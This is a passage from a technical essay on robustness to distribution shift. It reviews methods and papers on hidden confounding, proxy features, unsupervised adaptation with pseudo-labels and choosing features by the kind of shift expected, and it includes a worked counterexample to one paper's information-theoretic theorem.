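Each adjustment works very well if the explanation behind it is right and produces a large error if it is wrong. Keeping X without adjustment has the lowest worst-case error of the four options. Compared with dropping X, its error is 3.5 lower if C₁ rose and 0.5 higher if the instrument changed, so it is better on average if the chance that C₁ rose is above one in eight. Asking the technician who maintains the instrument might settle which of the two happened.

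For linear models, *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (2021) offers a compromise similar to anchor regression for cases where the shifting variable is hidden but has a noisy proxy. It protects against shifts of limited size in the hidden variable, but covers a strictly smaller set of shifts than it would if the developer had recorded the variable itself. How much smaller depends on the noise in the proxy, and that noise can't be identified from a single proxy.

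### Hidden confounding as an explanation

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, attribute the success of ordinary training and non-causal features to hidden confounders whose distribution differs between environments. They presented *When Shift Happens* at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2026. Their argument uses mutual information, I(A; B), which is the average reduction in uncertainty about A from learning B. It obeys the chain rule:

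I(A, B; C) = I(A; C) + I(B; C | A)

Let Z be a model's representation of the inputs, Ŷ the prediction it computes from Z, and E the environment. The information that the prediction carries about the label then breaks down as follows:

1. Ŷ adds nothing to Z, so I(Y; Ŷ) = I(Y; Z) − I(Y; Z | Ŷ). The last term, the residual, is the information that the prediction leaves unused.
2. Expanding I(Z, E; Y) in both orders gives I(Y; Z) = I(Y; Z | E) + I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | Z).
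3. Expanding I(Y, E; Z) in both orders gives I(Y; Z) = I(Y; Z | E) + I(Z; E) − I(Z; E | Y).

Reddy and colleagues average the last two lines and substitute the result into the first:

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(Y; Z | E) + ½[I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | Z)] + ½[I(Z; E) − I(Z; E | Y)] − I(Y; Z | Ŷ)

They call I(Y; Z | E) conditional informativeness. The first bracket is label shift minus concept shift, and the second is feature shift minus what they call variation. The formula is correct, but lines 2 and 3 also imply that the two brackets are always equal.

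When the inputs cause the label and a hidden confounder affects both, Reddy and colleagues claim that label shift is at least as large as concept shift and that variation is at least as large as feature shift. The first claim means that the first bracket cannot be negative, and the second means that the second bracket cannot be positive. Since the brackets are equal, both claims can hold only if both brackets are zero. For anticausal problems they reverse both claims, which again requires both brackets to be zero. They conclude that the brackets are always zero under hidden confounding, leaving conditional informativeness minus the residual. But the claims rest on d-separation, which shows whether a path is open, not how strong the dependence along it is.

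A small example contradicts the theorem. It has two equally common environments, and a hidden factor is present in every case of one and no case of the other. A yes/no feature matches the factor 90% of the time. The label is positive with probability 0.1, plus 0.4 if the feature is present and 0.4 if the factor is present. Label shift is then 0.42 bits, concept shift 0.06, feature shift 0.53 and variation 0.18, so both brackets equal 0.35. A prediction that copies the feature carries 0.42 bits of information about the label, whereas the theorem gives 0.06. The ICLR slides by Reddy and colleagues contain the same inequalities and theorem.

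By the chain rule, a predictor given both Z and the environment E has exactly I(Y; E | Z) more information about the label Y than one given Z alone. This favours learning a separate relation between Z and Y for each environment, as Reddy and colleagues recommend, but a developer without labels from the new environment has to find that environment's relation some other way.

Reddy and colleagues ran experiments on eight of the tabular datasets from TableShift. They estimated that label shift, concept shift and two kinds of input shift were all present, and took this as a sign of hidden confounding. But selection or a change in the label's own mechanism could produce the same pattern. The estimates also look unreliable. For hospital readmission, the estimated concept shift was 2.03, though a yes/no label contains at most one bit of information. The two brackets, which should be equal, were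 −1.96 and −0.01.

In new domains, XGBoost averaged 69.9% accuracy with causal features, 76.7% with arguably causal features and 77.0% with all features. All five training methods were more accurate with all features than with causal features alone, but three of them were 0.5 to 1.2 points less accurate with all features than with the arguably causal ones. These results came from randomly chosen settings, so they are weaker evidence than Nastl and Hardt's tuned comparison.

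In a simulation, adding more proxies for the hidden confounder steadily lowered the error. The environments differed only in the confounder, as in the case where C₁ changes, so the proxies' relationship to it stayed the same. Hidden confounding can therefore explain why non-causal features often help, but it doesn't guarantee that they will help when a proxy's own mechanism changes.

### Adjusting an unstable feature with stable predictions

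A developer who expects a non-causal feature to change may still be able to use it. In *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023) use predictions from stable features to relearn how the unstable ones relate to the label in the new population. Like the adaptation method of Sun and colleagues, this needs no labels from that population. Unlike that method, it also needs no labels for the unstable attribute in training.

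In the earlier example with two equally common classes, the core feature matches the label 80% of the time, and the tag's match rate has fallen to 10%.

1. Give each unlabelled case a random pseudo-label that is positive with the probability predicted from the core feature, 0.8 or 0.2. A pseudo-label is correct with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 in each class.
2. Measure how often tagged cases get a positive pseudo-label. Here the figure is 35.6%.
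3. Correct for the errors in the pseudo-labels. The true share of positives among tagged cases is (0.356 + 0.68 − 1) / (0.68 + 0.68 − 1) = 0.10.
4. Combine the two features by multiplying their odds and dividing by the overall odds of a positive label. A tagged case with a positive core feature has odds of 4 × 1/9, or a probability of 0.31, so the classifier now predicts the opposite of the tag.

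The result is 90% accurate, which is better than the core feature that supplied the pseudo-labels. Even a weak stable feature is enough in principle, but step 3 then divides by a number close to zero, which magnifies sampling error. A weak classifier causes the same problem in label shift estimation.

The method assumes that the stable and unstable features are independent given the label, and that the stable features still give the right probabilities. A change in class frequencies breaks the second assumption if the core feature is an effect of the label. The example with C₁ and C₂ breaks the first assumption, because C₂ and X are dependent given Y, so the method would not solve it either.

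On synthetic data of this kind, where the stable feature was right 75% of the time and the other feature's correlation with the label had reversed, Eastwood and colleagues report 89.2% accuracy with adaptation, compared with 74.9% for invariant risk minimization and 9.9% for ordinary training. On photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, where nobody knows whether the assumptions hold, adaptation added 2.1 to 2.9 points. On tumour slides, all the methods did about equally well after proper tuning.

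### Sorting and engineering proxies

Mazaheri, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Information Splitting*, consider a harder case in which every cause and effect of the label is hidden and the developer has only proxies for them. In that case no set of features is invariant, so they look for features that keep I(Y; M | X) small, where M is whatever changes between environments. Reddy and colleagues call this quantity concept shift.

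A proxy for a hidden cause of the label lowers sensitivity to the environment, because it reveals part of what changed. A proxy for a hidden effect can raise that sensitivity if the environment also alters the effect, because the effect is then a collider. In a simplified model, each proxy independently reveals its hidden variable with probability 0.6 and is otherwise blank. One proxy for a hidden cause then leaves 40% of the original sensitivity, and two leave 16%. For a hidden effect that the environment also alters, one proxy adds 60% of the possible sensitivity, and two add 84%.

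Mazaheri and colleagues start with a few proxies whose type is known and use them to classify the others. This works because, in their model, two proxies are dependent among cases with the same label exactly when they are proxies for the same hidden variable. When a proxy mixes stable and unstable information, the method extracts the stable part using models trained to predict some features from others. On census data from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic, the method improved income prediction in most of the states tested. The theory assumes that no hidden variable directly affects another and that no proxy directly affects another, which is doubtful for things like employment and place of residence.

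### Choosing by what is known about the shift

The right choice depends on how much the developer knows about the new population, and the most direct evidence should come first.

1. If labels are affordable, collect a random labelled sample from the new population and compare predictors with and without the doubtful features on it.
2. If the label's own mechanism is likely to change, new labels are necessary, because neither causes nor proxies are reliable.
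3. If a hidden cause is likely to shift but its proxy will work as before, keep the proxy. Adjust the predictions for the shift only with good reason to trust the proxy's mechanism.
4. If the feature's own mechanism is likely to change, estimate the size of the change. Keep the feature below the break-even point, such as v = 2 in the example, and otherwise drop it. If a stable feature is available that is independent of it given the label, relearn the feature's meaning from unlabelled cases instead.
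5. If the kind of shift is unknown but there are many past environments, including some where the feature became unreliable, learn a selection rule from them. Test the rule on environments held out from training, and compare it with always keeping the feature.
6. If there are few past environments, or different shifts would leave the same trace in the inputs, list the plausible shifts and work out each predictor's error under them. Then choose by the average error if the shifts have rough probabilities, or by the worst case if a large error would be unacceptable.
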